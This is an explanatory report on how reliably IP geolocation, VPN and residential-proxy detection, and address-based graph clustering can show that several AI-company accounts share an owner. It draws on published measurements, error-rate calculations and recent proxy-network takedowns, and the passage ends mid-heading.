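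Location databases were unreliable at the city level long before geofeeds. *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) summarises a 2011 study by Poese and colleagues, who compared several databases with records from a large European provider. The databases were often hundreds of kilometres off, and Poese and colleagues concluded that they could be called accurate for countries but not for cities. Leasing makes location data even less reliable, and Du and colleagues mention prefixes on a leasing marketplace that five databases placed on four different continents.

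An account that seems to jump from Lisbon to Singapore may therefore only have switched between two addresses that a database lists in different cities. Poese and colleagues also found that databases often gave a whole block of addresses one location, so two customers in different cities can appear to be in the same one. If an investigator has already counted a match on the prefix, a match on the location that a database derived from that prefix adds no evidence.

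## How are VPNs and proxies detected, and how reliable is it?

An AI company can often detect that a connection came through a VPN or proxy, but this doesn't show who owns the account. Detection is useful mainly for judging how much weight to give other evidence. A shared VPN server address is only weak evidence that two accounts have the same owner, and different addresses are only weak evidence of separate owners if the accounts use residential proxies.

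Most people who use a VPN have ordinary, lawful reasons. Employees use one to reach their firm's internal systems, and travellers use one to protect their traffic on hotel Wi-Fi. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which most VPN users wanted privacy and security. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido, 2026) used four VPN services to study how websites look from 14 countries. Millions of people in heavily censored regions depend on proxies to reach the open internet, according to *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (Xue, Stanley and colleagues, 2025).

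### Lists of known exits

The simplest way to recognise a relay is to look up its address in a list. A company can build such a list by subscribing to a VPN service, connecting through each server and visiting its own website, which logs the exit address. VPN services usually have few enough servers for this to work. Singh and colleagues saw 221 exit addresses in three weeks, or about four for each combination of service and country. They were not trying to find every server, but a company that wanted a full list could keep reconnecting until no new addresses appeared.

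Residential proxies are much harder to list. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, sent 58.5 million test requests through two residential proxy services and recorded 2.12 million exit addresses. People in homes and offices also use those addresses for their own traffic, so even a correctly listed address does not show that a particular connection came through the proxy.

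The entries also go out of date. IPinfo says 10% of its data on privacy services changes every month. Digital Element, another vendor of address data, warns that many systems record only whether an address acted as a proxy within a fixed period, not whether it still does. If an internet provider gives its customers new addresses every day, as Deutsche Telekom did in the measurements described earlier, a proxy flag set yesterday now applies to a different household.

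A list can correctly identify a relay but give the wrong location for it. IPinfo (2025) reported that 17 of the 20 VPN services it examined had servers whose traffic came out somewhere other than advertised. IPinfo sells a competing source of location data, but academic measurements also suggest that some advertised locations are wrong. Ramesh and colleagues found six VPN addresses, supposedly in Latin America, that replied to a server in the American Midwest in 28 to 52 milliseconds, too fast for the distances.

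Published accuracy figures for commercial lists deserve caution. *SNITCH* (Schwartz, Manor and Otung, 2025) gives a range of 95% to 99%, but it cites the companies that sell the lists, and independent tests seem to be rare. Accuracy is also a poor measure of a detector for something uncommon. If 1% of connections come through relays, an empty list is 99% accurate, because it classifies every direct connection correctly. A buyer needs to know both the share of relays that the list catches (its sensitivity, or recall) and the share of direct connections that it wrongly flags (its false positive rate).

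### Measuring two round trips

A server can also look for a relay in the timing of the connection itself, without any list. When a customer uses a typical residential proxy, the exit node opens its own TCP connection to the AI company. The encrypted session, which uses a protocol called TLS, still runs between the AI company and the customer's machine, because the exit node passes the encrypted data along without decrypting it. The AI company can therefore measure the distance to two different machines:

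1. While opening the TCP connection, the server sends its reply and waits for the acknowledgement. The exit node acknowledges it after, say, 20 ms.
2. While setting up encryption, the server sends a message that only the customer's machine can answer. The message travels through the exit node and the proxy service's own servers to the customer, and the answer returns the same way after 180 ms.
3. The server subtracts the first time from the second. On a direct connection the difference would be close to zero, but here it is 160 ms.

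The AI company has to take both measurements at its front end, where the customer's connection arrives.

In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues tested this method on 92.7 million connections over 110 days in early 2022. They rented 22 cloud machines in 11 locations, from Brazil to Japan, and had them contact one another directly and through four residential proxy services. The difference was 20 ms or less for 97% of direct connections, but for fewer than 1% of connections through each proxy service. With a threshold of 50 ms, the test wrongly flagged 0.04% of direct connections and missed 1.93% of proxied ones.

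Delays vary from packet to packet, and a slow TCP acknowledgement can hide the gap. Chiapponi and colleagues therefore recalculated the results using the slowest TCP round trip in each connection. The test still missed only 9.68% of relayed connections. It also worked when client and server were in a region where the proxy service had many exit nodes, probably because the traffic still detoured through the service's own servers.

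These error rates are probably a little optimistic, since the researchers chose the 50 ms threshold after trying several values on their own data. All the direct connections also ran between cloud machines, so the false positive rate is a reasonable guide for API calls, which mostly come from servers. Sign-ups and console logins might produce more false positives, because they often come over home Wi-Fi or mobile connections, which have more erratic delays.

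In a student project, *Residential Proxy Detection*, Barnes and Vezich Tamayo found a similarly clear separation with another set of servers. They sent 623 to 977 connections through one residential proxy service to each of five regions. The median difference was about 4 ms for direct connections and 246 to 265 ms for relayed ones.

### Why a VPN or an API reseller looks different

The test works only if TCP and TLS end at different machines, which is not true of every relay. In the table, an address in Paris is 20 ms from the AI company's server, and the customer behind any relay at that address is another 160 ms away.

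| What is at the Paris address | TCP round trip | TLS round trip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own laptop | 20 ms | 20 ms | 0 ms |
| A proxy that ends the TCP connection | 20 ms | 180 ms | 160 ms |
| A VPN server | 180 ms | 180 ms | 0 ms |
| An API reseller's server | 20 ms | 20 ms | 0 ms |

A VPN normally carries whole packets through its tunnel, so the customer's own machine both acknowledges the TCP connection and answers the TLS message. Both round trips take 180 ms, so the test doesn't detect the VPN. But 180 ms is suspiciously slow for Paris, and an AI company could notice this if it knew how long a reply from that address should take. Some commercial VPN services do end the TCP connection at their own server, according to Schwartz and colleagues, so the proxy test works on them too.

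An API reseller's server ends both the TCP connection and the encrypted session, and makes its own requests to the AI company. The AI company measures the distance to that server and learns nothing about the customers behind it. A tutoring site's server would produce the same timing. If the reseller sends its calls through residential proxies, a timing difference appears, but it reflects the distance to the reseller's server, not to its customers. Chiapponi and colleagues point out that company firewalls that decrypt staff traffic also look like direct connections.

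### Timing tests for VPNs

Ramesh and colleagues built a system that compares the round-trip time to the user's browser with the round-trip time to the IP address visible to the server. A web page in the browser answers 100 small messages, and the system keeps the fastest reply. It then pings the visible address by sending a packet that triggers an automatic reply. In their example, a user in India connects to an American server through a VPN server in Canada. Her browser answers after 250 ms, but the VPN server answers the ping after 35 ms.

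Many home connections ignore pings. When Ramesh and colleagues pinged a million random addresses, only about 10% replied. The system therefore also sends packets inside the connection the browser has already opened, and sets them to expire after one hop, two hops and so on. Routers on the way report the expired packets, and the system uses the report from the point closest to the user. It treats a difference of more than 50 ms as a sign of a distant VPN or proxy.

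The researchers made 891 measurements themselves and collected 283 from volunteers in 37 countries. They report two false positives among 210 direct connections, or 0.95%. With so few connections, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 3.4%. The system also flagged a volunteer who had reported a direct connection but was using iCloud Private Relay, apparently without realising it.

The published rate of missed relays, 2.9%, counts only VPN servers more than 650 miles from the user, because the researchers were looking for people who disguise their country. Overall, 14.1% of the VPN and proxy measurements fell below the threshold. Among the volunteers, who chose their own VPN servers, the share was 36.1%. These higher figures matter more to an AI company that wants to know whether an address is shared, because it needs to find nearby VPN servers too.

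The system also needs a browser to run its code, so an AI company could use it for sign-ups and console logins, but not for API calls from a customer's program.

Schwartz and colleagues designed a test to work even if the VPN server ignores pings. Their system looks up the visible address in a location database and picks the three nearest landmarks, which are RIPE Atlas probes within 200 kilometres of that location. It pings the landmarks to estimate how long a reply from that area should take. If the customer's replies take much longer, the system reports a VPN. In the Paris example, the landmarks would reply in about 20 ms and the customer in 180 ms.

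In September and October 2024, Schwartz and colleagues tested this on 130,000 connections from more than 24,000 addresses. After they discarded cases in which the system was not confident enough, accuracy was between 89% and 93% in North America, Europe and Oceania. It was lower in South America, Africa and parts of Asia, where delays are less predictable. As with crowded IPv4 addresses, honest customers in those regions would be misclassified more often.

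Landmarks were missing in many places, so the system could test only 17,300 of the 42,000 addresses used for direct connections. Home connections were also slower than nearby business networks, where many landmarks are, and this caused false positives. An error in the location database can also cause false positives by making the system use landmarks in the wrong city.

Across all regions, the system caught 93.9% of VPN connections, 89.7% of its flags were correct, and its accuracy was 89.1%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of direct connections. The share of correct flags was this high only because nearly two-thirds of the connections in the test came through VPNs.

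### Traffic seen near the exit node

An internet provider can see more of a residential proxy than an AI company can, because it carries both the tunnel between the exit node and the proxy service and the relayed traffic between the exit node and websites or APIs. An AI company sees only the connections made to it.

To study this traffic, Huang and colleagues ran exit nodes in the United States and China for three services that pay people to share their bandwidth, and captured over 3 terabytes of data in 116 million traffic flows. They trained a classifier to recognise relayed flows from the first five packets. It detected 93.04% of them, and 92.87% of the flows it flagged were relayed. Another classifier, for the tunnels, detected 91.39%, and 95.71% of its flags were correct.

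In *Beyond RTT*, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) tested both positions with one large residential proxy service. They ran its software on a simulated phone that also browsed the web automatically, and collected about 900 gigabytes of traffic over 15 months. From the internet provider's position, their classifier caught 98.08% of tunnel connections, and 99.42% of the connections it flagged were tunnels. Tunnels stood out because they stayed open for a long time and uploaded a lot of data.

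To find the relayed connections, the researchers compared the amount of data in the tunnel with the amount in each of the other connections during every tenth of a second. When the exit node downloads a page for a proxy customer, a similar amount of data soon leaves through the tunnel. An AI company cannot make this comparison without the internet provider's help.

Ali and colleagues trained a classifier to detect relayed connections from the website's side, using features such as the timing and size of the first 20 packets. It caught 98.15% of relayed connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones. However, the direct connections came from the researchers' automated browser, while the relayed ones came from software run by the proxy service's customers, so the classifier may have learned some differences between the programs as well as between direct and relayed traffic. Ali and colleagues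 also found that detection by timing alone is fragile, because a relay's operator can influence the timing.

Content delivery networks have another advantage because they see requests to many websites. Cloudflare's *Using machine learning to detect bot attacks that leverage residential proxies* (2024) announced a new model for this purpose. According to the company, operators of advanced bots get past blocks on countries, networks and request rates by moving to new addresses until they blend in with ordinary visitors. Cloudflare says the model identifies this abuse, but this is a claim about its own product. The model is also meant to find bots, not everyone who uses a proxy.

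### What the error rates mean for a million accounts

Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if few customers use relays. In an invented example, 1% of an AI company's million accounts, or 10,000, use residential proxies. The detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 9,000 accounts correctly and 9,900 (1% of 990,000) wrongly, so about 48% of the 18,900 flagged accounts use a residential proxy.

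The next table applies the measured error rates to the same million accounts, again with 10,000 of them behind the kind of relay each detector is designed to detect.

| Detector | Relays caught | Direct connections flagged | Accounts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 18,900 | 48% |
| Chiapponi and colleagues, residential proxies | 98% | 0.04% | 10,200 | 96% |
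| Ali and colleagues, website's position | 98% | 0.2% | 11,800 | 83% |
| Ramesh and colleagues, mostly VPNs | 86% | 0.95% | 18,000 | 48% |
| Schwartz and colleagues, VPNs | 94% | about 20% | 204,000 | 5% |

The detectors catch between 86% and 98% of relays, but the share of their flags that are correct ranges from 5% to 96%. Almost all of that variation comes from the false positive rate. For a rare kind of relay, an AI company should therefore care more about slightly lowering the false positive rate than about catching a few more relays.

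Ali and colleagues measured this effect by keeping 2,000 direct connections in the test and reducing the number of relayed ones. With only ten relayed connections, the classifier caught all ten but also flagged four direct ones, so about 71% of its flags were correct, compared with nearly 99% in the original test. Ten connections are too few for a precise estimate, but a decline is expected when relayed connections make up a smaller share of the total.

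A flag is more reliable when the investigator already has grounds for suspicion. In a group where half the accounts use residential proxies, about 99% of the flags from the detector in the invented example would be correct, even with the same error rates, because there are far fewer direct customers to flag by mistake.

The calculation also assumes one verdict per account, but a busy API customer may open thousands of connections. With a false positive rate of 0.04% per connection, an honest customer with 1,000 connections would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. A company that flagged an account after a single positive result would therefore flag a large share of its busiest customers. It can avoid most of these errors by looking at the proportion of an account's connections that are flagged, but not errors that recur for the same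 reason. For example, a customer whose line always has erratic delays may fail the test repeatedly.

### Two flagged accounts can have different owners

Even if the detector correctly flags two accounts, the flags are weak evidence that the accounts share an owner. In the invented example, the detector flags 18,900 accounts. Suppose the owner of one of them has one other account, which is also flagged. The investigator still has about 18,900 candidates for that other account. The likelihood ratio for two flags is at most about 53 (1 divided by 1.89%), far too small to overcome prior odds of one in a million.

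If a list names the VPN service, the name can narrow the search. Suppose only 50 of the million customers use a certain small VPN, and an owner uses the same service for both accounts 60% of the time. Two accounts on that service would then have about a 1.2% chance of sharing an owner. That is much higher than for two arbitrary flagged accounts, but far too low to treat them as one customer.

Detection errors can also distort the evidence from addresses. If a detector misses a VPN server with 100 unrelated API customers, an investigator may mistake its address for a household's. Using the earlier table for shared addresses, she would put the probability of a shared owner at 98% when it is really about 0.5%, and would probably merge accounts that have different owners.

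Conversely, if a home address is wrongly flagged as a VPN exit, an investigator may dismiss a match there even though it is good evidence that one person owned both accounts. Before dismissing it, she can check how many other customers have used the address.

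## How do residential proxy networks work, and what do they do to address evidence?

A residential proxy service can spread one customer's requests over thousands of home connections. Two accounts with the same owner may then have no address in common, while each shares addresses with unrelated households. An investigator may still find that both accounts use the same pool of exit nodes, but this is usually weak evidence of a shared owner because many proxy brands sell access to the same pools.

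### From the customer to the exit node

In most services the customer never contacts the exit node directly. A request to an AI company travels like this:

1. The customer's program connects to the proxy service's gateway and names the destination.
2. The gateway chooses an exit node, for example a television box in Izmir, and passes the request on.
3. Software on the box opens a connection to the AI company, which logs the household's public address.
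4. The answer returns to the customer by the same route.

A device on a home network has to contact the proxy service first, since home routers normally block connections from outside. In IPIDEA, a large network that Google disrupted in January 2026, each device requested a list of servers from a central server, then regularly checked one of them for traffic to relay, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Resident Evil* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2019), the first large study of residential proxies, had already found hidden servers between the gateways and the exit nodes of several services.

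The customer can usually choose either a new exit node for every request or a session, in which the gateway keeps using one exit node until a set time runs out or the device goes offline. At two of the five services that Mi and colleagues tested, an address lasted between one and ten minutes. Every API call includes the account's key, so an account that changes exit nodes with each request can appear in an AI company's logs at hundreds of addresses in an hour. Somebody who logs in to the console through a session may appear at only one address, and the visit looks like an ordinary login from home.

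If the destination doesn't respond, the service may retry from another home's IP address. Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard, in *Inside Residential IP Proxies* (2023), sent requests through three services to a server configured never to reply. The services tried an average of three to four addresses per request, usually in different countries.

### Paid sharing, hidden code and infected devices

Some owners install the proxy software themselves. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) describes bandwidth-sharing apps that offer a little money or a premium feature in return for the use of an idle connection. Khan, Chiapponi and colleagues ran eight such programs over seven and a half months for *A First Look at User-Installed Residential Proxies From a Network Operator's Perspective* (2024), and earned $53.54 in total, plus the free use of a VPN.

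Other exit nodes come from apps with a different purpose, such as games or free VPNs. The app's developer adds a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code that relays strangers' traffic in the background. IPIDEA typically paid developers for each download. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) also lists browser extensions, pirated video games, smart-TV apps and cheap digital picture frames as sources.

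*Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (Clark, Guan and Liao, 2026) examines 3,781 Android apps that contain code from eight proxy providers. Because many apps contain the same software kit, the researchers could train a program to recognise the provider from the structure of the code. The program scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.72 when the training data included no version of the apps used for testing. It also assigned a proxy provider to 5.2% of a separate set of apps from Google's store, so a positive result is a reason to inspect an app but doesn't prove that it contains a proxy.

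The researchers then found that APKPure, an Android app store, no longer listed 80% of the 1,508 distinct apps they had collected. Of the 212 apps they could still analyse, the classifier assigned 65.6% to the same provider as before, and the provider's markers in the code confirmed 93% of those results. Removing one app from a store therefore leaves others with the same kit in place. The developers of some of these apps had also published 26 other apps with a proxy kit.

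Malware adds some devices to a network, occasionally before anyone buys them. On 2 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* announced the end of a network that Google says the device maker Videostrong deliberately built for profit. The network had compromised more than 1.3 million television boxes, according to IPinfo's *Inside Japan's Residential Proxy Networks and the Challenges of Detecting Abuse*.

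### Did the owners agree?

Some proxy services say on their websites that they obtained their exit nodes "ethically". Khan and colleagues found that this usually means the node's owner knows that third parties will use the connection, explicitly agrees, and receives compensation. But the market is unregulated, so each service can define the word for itself.

Mi and colleagues found several reasons to doubt such claims. Of the five services they studied in 2017, only Luminati, now called Bright Data, openly recruited ordinary users. They also probed the addresses and identified devices at 547,497 of them, including internet-connected appliances or network equipment at 237,029. About 69% of these were routers or similar equipment, which may have just connected a computer whose owner had agreed to join the network. Webcams and video recorders, found at about 17,000 addresses, are harder to explain,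 since few people would knowingly sign up a security camera.

The team also matched its test requests with traffic logs from a security company and found 67 programs that had relayed the requests. Fifty of these programs were flagged as malicious by at least one antivirus product. But the logs covered only programs the security company already considered potentially unwanted, so the proportion flagged among all proxy software was probably lower.

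Clark and colleagues cite earlier work by Mi, which found that Android apps often asked for consent in a misleading way or not at all. Writing about IPIDEA, Google said some users may have installed the software knowingly. None of these studies measured what share of device owners had agreed.

Even if an owner agrees to share their connection, most internet providers forbid customers to resell it, as Khan and colleagues point out, and the apps did not warn users of this at registration. The owner also can't agree on behalf of flatmates, whose traffic leaves from the same address.

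### How large are the pools?

Mi and colleagues bought access to five services between June and November 2017 and sent 62 million requests through them to their own servers. Each request named a different web address, so the researchers could match each request they sent with the one that arrived. They recorded 6.18 million exit IP addresses at 52,905 internet providers. A classifier labelled 95% of the addresses residential. Ninety percent of the addresses relayed traffic for no more than about 14.5 minutes.

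Chiapponi and colleagues analysed 69.9 million proxied requests from the 110-day experiment that had also tested the comparison of TCP and TLS round trips. They used four services, one of which ended their subscription after 13 days, and saw over 13 million addresses. Oxylabs advertised a pool of 100 million addresses and Smartproxy one of 40 million. To check these claims, the researchers added up the new addresses they saw each day and fitted a curve that gradually levels off:

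addresses seen after *x* days = *a* × (1 − e^(−(*x* − *b*)/*c*))

The curve approaches the level *a*, and *b* and *c* set its starting point and speed. The estimates were about 14 million for Oxylabs and 15 million for Smartproxy, far below the advertised figures, and over 8 million for Proxyrack, twice what it claimed. All three are rough because the researchers extrapolated from 110 days of data to more than three years. The estimates are also for addresses, which can greatly outnumber devices.

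The experiment also shows that exit addresses rarely reappear at the same destination. For the three services with data for the whole period, 49% to 61% of addresses appeared more than once across the experiment. At a typical single server, which received about a million requests through each service, only 16% to 23% did. When counting only requests from one client machine to one server, 1.3% to 6% did.

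Chiapponi and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate effort by the services to avoid repeats on the same route, but chance would explain it too. Each pair of machines exchanged only about 46,000 requests through a given service. If the service had picked addresses at random from its pool of millions, fewer than 1% would have been repeats. A small sample should therefore contain few repeats, whatever the service's strategy.

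More recent figures come from IPinfo, which has a commercial interest in showing that static lists are inadequate. In Japan it observed 460,812 IPv4 addresses in residential proxy services between 9 October and 8 November 2026, including about 22,000 in data centres. Including IPv6, the total was 738,374. The Japanese IPv4 total had grown by about 40% since August, while the worldwide pool had shrunk by about 3%. Japan's 1.09% share implies a worldwide total of roughly 42 million IPv4 addresses. Better detection by IPinfo could account for some of the Japanese growth.

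### One campaign at 9,000 addresses

Khan and colleagues studied what customers do with these proxies by running exit nodes. They ran each of the eight bandwidth-sharing programs on its own Windows machine with its own public IP address, and recorded 368 gigabytes of relayed traffic up to July 2024. The machines were not on a home broadband network, but several address databases labelled their addresses residential, and several of the services accepted them as residential.

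About 99% of the traffic was encrypted, so the researchers could usually see where a connection went but not what it contained. Some connections went to the dating apps Tinder and happn, mostly between 08:00 and 22:00 UTC. Khan and colleagues suspect romance fraud by people posing as Western Europeans, because legitimate users would have little reason to pay for such a proxy. The timing suggests that people rather than programs were using the apps, but it doesn't show why.

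Khan and colleagues also looked for connections whose encryption settings matched those of a phishing toolkit. One service had 286,037 matches, but 99.9% of these were the proxy program contacting its own company. They matched because the program and the toolkit are written in the same programming language. On other services, the matches included connections to the login pages of PayPal and Booking.com. Khan and colleagues consider phishing very likely, though they could not read those connections either.

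Their clearest result came from a company that protects travel websites from automated price collection. On 16 May 2024, one of the researchers' exit nodes relayed a single request to a protected site. Within the same hour, the company blocked 9,099 requests with the same technical signature from 9,021 addresses in 1,736 autonomous systems and 153 countries. Only about 70 of these addresses sent more than one request.

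The travel company grouped the requests into one campaign using features other than their addresses. An investigator who compared only addresses would have seen about 9,000 unrelated visitors. Khan and colleagues did not identify who was behind the signature, and several people could have used the same software. The researchers also had only one exit node per service, so their three case studies don't show what share of proxy traffic is fraudulent.

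### What happened after the IPIDEA takedown

In late January 2026, Google took down domains that IPIDEA used to control devices, route traffic and market its software. It also set Android's built-in protection to warn users about apps containing IPIDEA's kits and remove them. Google said it had reduced the pool by millions of devices, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026). iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reported that Google had found the network included at least 13 proxy and VPN brands, more than 600 Android apps, 3,075 Windows programs and about 7,400 servers for directing traffic.

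Google also said that over 550 of the threat groups it tracks had used IPIDEA exit nodes in one week that month. That count depends on attributing each address to IPIDEA. If a device was also an exit node for another proxy service, some of the groups may have used it through that service.

Other networks soon replaced some of the lost supply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that operators who lose their own devices start reselling capacity bought from competitors. The post also announced another action, on 2 July, against NetNut, which Google estimated had at least 2 million devices. Google worked with the FBI and others, and again claimed to have removed millions of devices from the available pool. It had "high confidence" that many popular brands were selling access to NetNut under their own names.

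Takedowns continued in the autumn. By mid-October, Dutch police and their partners had seized servers of a service that used 178,000 infected devices, according to Cybernews' *Dutch police take down malicious proxy network exploiting 178,000 devices*. The action against XCPE followed in November. By then, Japan's government had set up an alliance against residential proxies after linking attacks through household devices to about 3 billion yen in online banking fraud in 2024. In the United States, soon after the IPIDEA takedown, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) had called on policymakers to act.

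The 3% decline that IPinfo reported between August and November shows that the overall supply was still large after these actions. It does not measure the effect of the IPIDEA and NetNut takedowns, which came before August, and the XCPE takedown came late in the period. An AI company should still expect customers of a disrupted service to reappear through other exit nodes, perhaps while buying from the same brand.

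### Many brands, the same exit nodes

Mi and colleagues counted an address as shared by two services only if they had reached it through both within the same hour, which largely rules out the address having moved from one household to another in between. By this rule, 36% of Geosurf's addresses also belonged to Proxies Online. The two services used nine of the same programs and some of the same hidden servers, and the researchers concluded that one company probably ran both. A third service, IAPS Security, appeared to be reselling Luminati's exit nodes.

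Five years later, Chiapponi and colleagues found that Oxylabs and Smartproxy had more than 60% of their addresses in common. Because they compared addresses over the whole 110 days, some matches could have come from internet providers reassigning addresses to other households. But the other pairs of services, compared the same way, shared only 2% to 13%, so reassignment alone is unlikely to explain the 60%.

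Between 5 October and 3 November 2026, Layer3 Intel, a security firm that monitors proxy services, found its test requests leaving through the network of the Executive Office of the President of the United States 236 times, through six addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Residential proxy traffic caught leaving the White House network* (2026), 28 proxy services offered the route. Another firm, Synthient, believed with "high confidence" that the cause was a video-sharing app with 12 proxy kits.

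If Synthient is right, one device could supply a dozen services that have no agreement with each other. Resale could explain the rest of the overlap between pools. One address would also appear in two pools if two devices behind the same router ran different kits.

### What rotation does to a match

Two accounts can still share IP addresses even if their exit nodes change constantly. If a service had one million exit addresses and picked one at random for each request, two accounts that each used *k* addresses would have *k*²/1,000,000 in common on average.

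| Addresses used by each account | Expected in common | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| 200 | 0.04 | about 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 3,000 | 9 | over 99.9% |

These figures are the same whether one person owns both accounts or two strangers use the same service, so a shared address indicates a shared proxy pool but not a shared owner. An investigator who treated the address as an ordinary home connection would put far too much weight on the match.

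Chiapponi and colleagues measured this kind of overlap. At one service, each of their 22 client machines reached a typical server through about 43,000 addresses. The total would have been about 950,000 if the machines had shared none, but the server logged only about 600,000 different addresses. All 22 machines used the same customer account, so the experiment does not prove that unrelated customers overlap as much, though the researchers found no sign that services reserve addresses for particular customers.

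When one actor owns two quieter accounts, they usually have no address in common (96% of pairs in the second row of the table), so finding no match is almost no evidence of separate owners.

### The household's own account

Residential proxies also produce false matches with the people whose homes are used as exit nodes. If a banned account has sent requests through 5,000 homes, each with an expected 0.01 unrelated API accounts, as before, about 50 innocent customers will share an address with it. If the exit nodes were behind CGNATs with 1.3 unrelated accounts per address, there would be about 6,500. A company that banned everyone who shared an address with this account would ban many people for traffic they didn't know about.

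The household's account may use the address every evening for months, while a relayed account may use it only once. Requiring both accounts to use the address within the same few minutes would remove many of the false matches, but not if the customer runs a program at home all day. The investigator can also measure the round-trip times on each account's connections, which should differ only for the relayed account.

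Reputation lists, which flag addresses after abuse, work poorly against residential proxies. Mi and colleagues found only 2.2% of the exit addresses on any of the lists they checked. When they had seen an address before a list added it, the delay averaged 22 days and reached 136.

Even when an address is added promptly to a list of proxies, the listing mostly affects traffic that didn't come through the proxy. If an address relays requests for 15 minutes and stays on the list for 30 days, it was an active relay for about 0.03% of that time. For the rest, the flag applies to the household's own traffic, or to that of whoever gets the address next. Google warns that people whose devices become exit nodes may find that services flag or block their legitimate traffic.

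The owner may also be suspected of a crime. Dutch police, who had taken down one such service, warned that criminals' use of it could lead investigators to wrongly flag the addresses of innocent people and businesses. The number of people at risk is uncertain. Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, reported the twenty million figure as a claim by the Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, but IP connections are not the same as households.

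Exit nodes can also expose other devices in the home. According to Synthient research cited by Layer3, the Kimwolf botnet reached at least 2 million devices through residential proxy networks. Most were Android devices that accepted outside commands. An investigator who traces abuse to a home connection may therefore have found a victim rather than the person responsible.

### What membership of the same pool can show

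An investigator can sometimes identify the proxy pool an account uses by comparing the account's addresses with exit nodes that researchers or vendors have recorded. The mix of countries and devices may help too. In the experiment by Chiapponi and colleagues, about 93% of one service's connections had packet settings typical of Windows, while about 97% of the connections through two others, Oxylabs and Smartproxy, had settings typical of Linux, Android or Apple systems. An investigator could not have used the device mix to tell Oxylabs customers from Smartproxy customers.

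If two accounts use the same proxy pool, how strongly that suggests a shared owner depends on how many other proxied accounts use the pool. Suppose an AI company has 10,000 accounts behind residential proxies. After considering the proxies, an investigator estimates a 20% probability that two of these accounts share an owner. She assumes that an owner of both would use the same pool for them 90% of the time.

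If only 50 of the 10,000 accounts use a small, separate pool, a match there has a likelihood ratio of 180 (0.9 divided by 0.005) and raises the probability of one owner from 20% to about 98%. If the small brand instead resells exit nodes from a pool that 5,000 of the accounts use, the ratio is only 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), and the probability rises to about 31%. An investigator who knew the brand but not its supplier could therefore greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

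Takedowns can reveal that accounts share a proxy pool, even without a list of the pool's addresses. When a network loses millions of devices, the accounts that depend on it may stop sending requests or start sending them from other countries on the same day. But accounts belonging to the service's other customers would change at the same time. Once the operator buys capacity from a competitor, accounts that previously used different pools may appear in the same one, even though their owners changed nothing.

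Timing within a session is more informative. In a pool with a million available exit nodes, two unrelated customers would rarely get the same one in the same minute, and hardly ever several times in a row. Two accounts that repeatedly switch to the same new exit node at the same time are probably sharing one gateway session, and therefore one customer's proxy subscription. That customer could still be an API reseller or an agency, with different people behind the two accounts.

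## How is network evidence combined with other signs to group accounts?

Comparing accounts in pairs is not enough to group them. Account 1 may share an IP address with account 2, and account 2 with account 3, while accounts 1 and 3 have none in common. One person may own all three, or the owner of account 2 may share a home with the owner of account 1 and an office with the owner of account 3. Large platforms faced this problem years ago with spam and fake profiles. They treated accounts as points joined by lines, called a graph, and searched it for clusters.

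### From addresses to groups

A company can build such a graph in five steps:

1. It puts accounts on one side and addresses or prefixes on the other, and draws a line wherever an account used an address.
2. It joins two accounts directly if they used the same address within a chosen time window.
3. It gives each of these new lines a weight, which is higher for rare addresses and for visits close together in time.
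4. It deletes the lines whose weight is below a threshold.
5. It applies a clustering rule to the rest. The simplest rule, connected components, puts two accounts in one group if any path of lines leads from one to the other.

The matching weight from record linkage, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, also works here. The next table uses base-10 logarithms and the earlier example of a company with a million accounts, where the odds before any comparison were one in a million. At a weight of 6, two accounts are as likely as not to share an owner, and each further point multiplies the odds by ten. Accounts A, B and C used one home connection, and D, E and F used another. C and D also used the same CGNAT address.

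| Pairs | Shared address | Unrelated accounts expected there | Weight | Odds of one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, B–C | First home | 0.01 | 7.7 | 50 to 1 |
| D–E, D–F, E–F | Second home | 0.01 | 7.7 | 50 to 1 |
| C–D | CGNAT | 100 | 3.7 | 1 to 200 |

If the company ignores the weights, connected components puts all six accounts in one group, because a path runs from A through C and D to F. A threshold of 7, which corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, removes the line between C and D and leaves two groups of three. The two groups could still have the same owner, but the CGNAT address is too weak as evidence to join them.

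A single wrong line can create more false pairs in a graph than in a list of pairs. The line between C and D directly joins only one pair, but connected components puts all six accounts in one group. A, B and C then each appear to share an owner with D, E and F, which makes nine false pairs. Between two groups of a thousand accounts, one wrong line would create a million. The method would also add the hundred or so other customers on the CGNAT address, and everyone who shares a home IP address with any of them.

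Residential proxies can also merge unrelated accounts into one group, even if no single address is used by many accounts. If 10,000 accounts each use 20 exit addresses picked at random from a pool of one million, any two accounts have a 0.04% chance of a match, as calculated earlier. But each account has 9,999 possible partners, so it has about four matches on average. In a large random graph, one giant component usually forms once the average number of lines per point exceeds one. With an average of four, it would contain about 98% of the accounts, even if every account had a different owner. The company would have to recognise the exit addresses and reduce their weight before looking for groups.

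### Counting how often accounts meet

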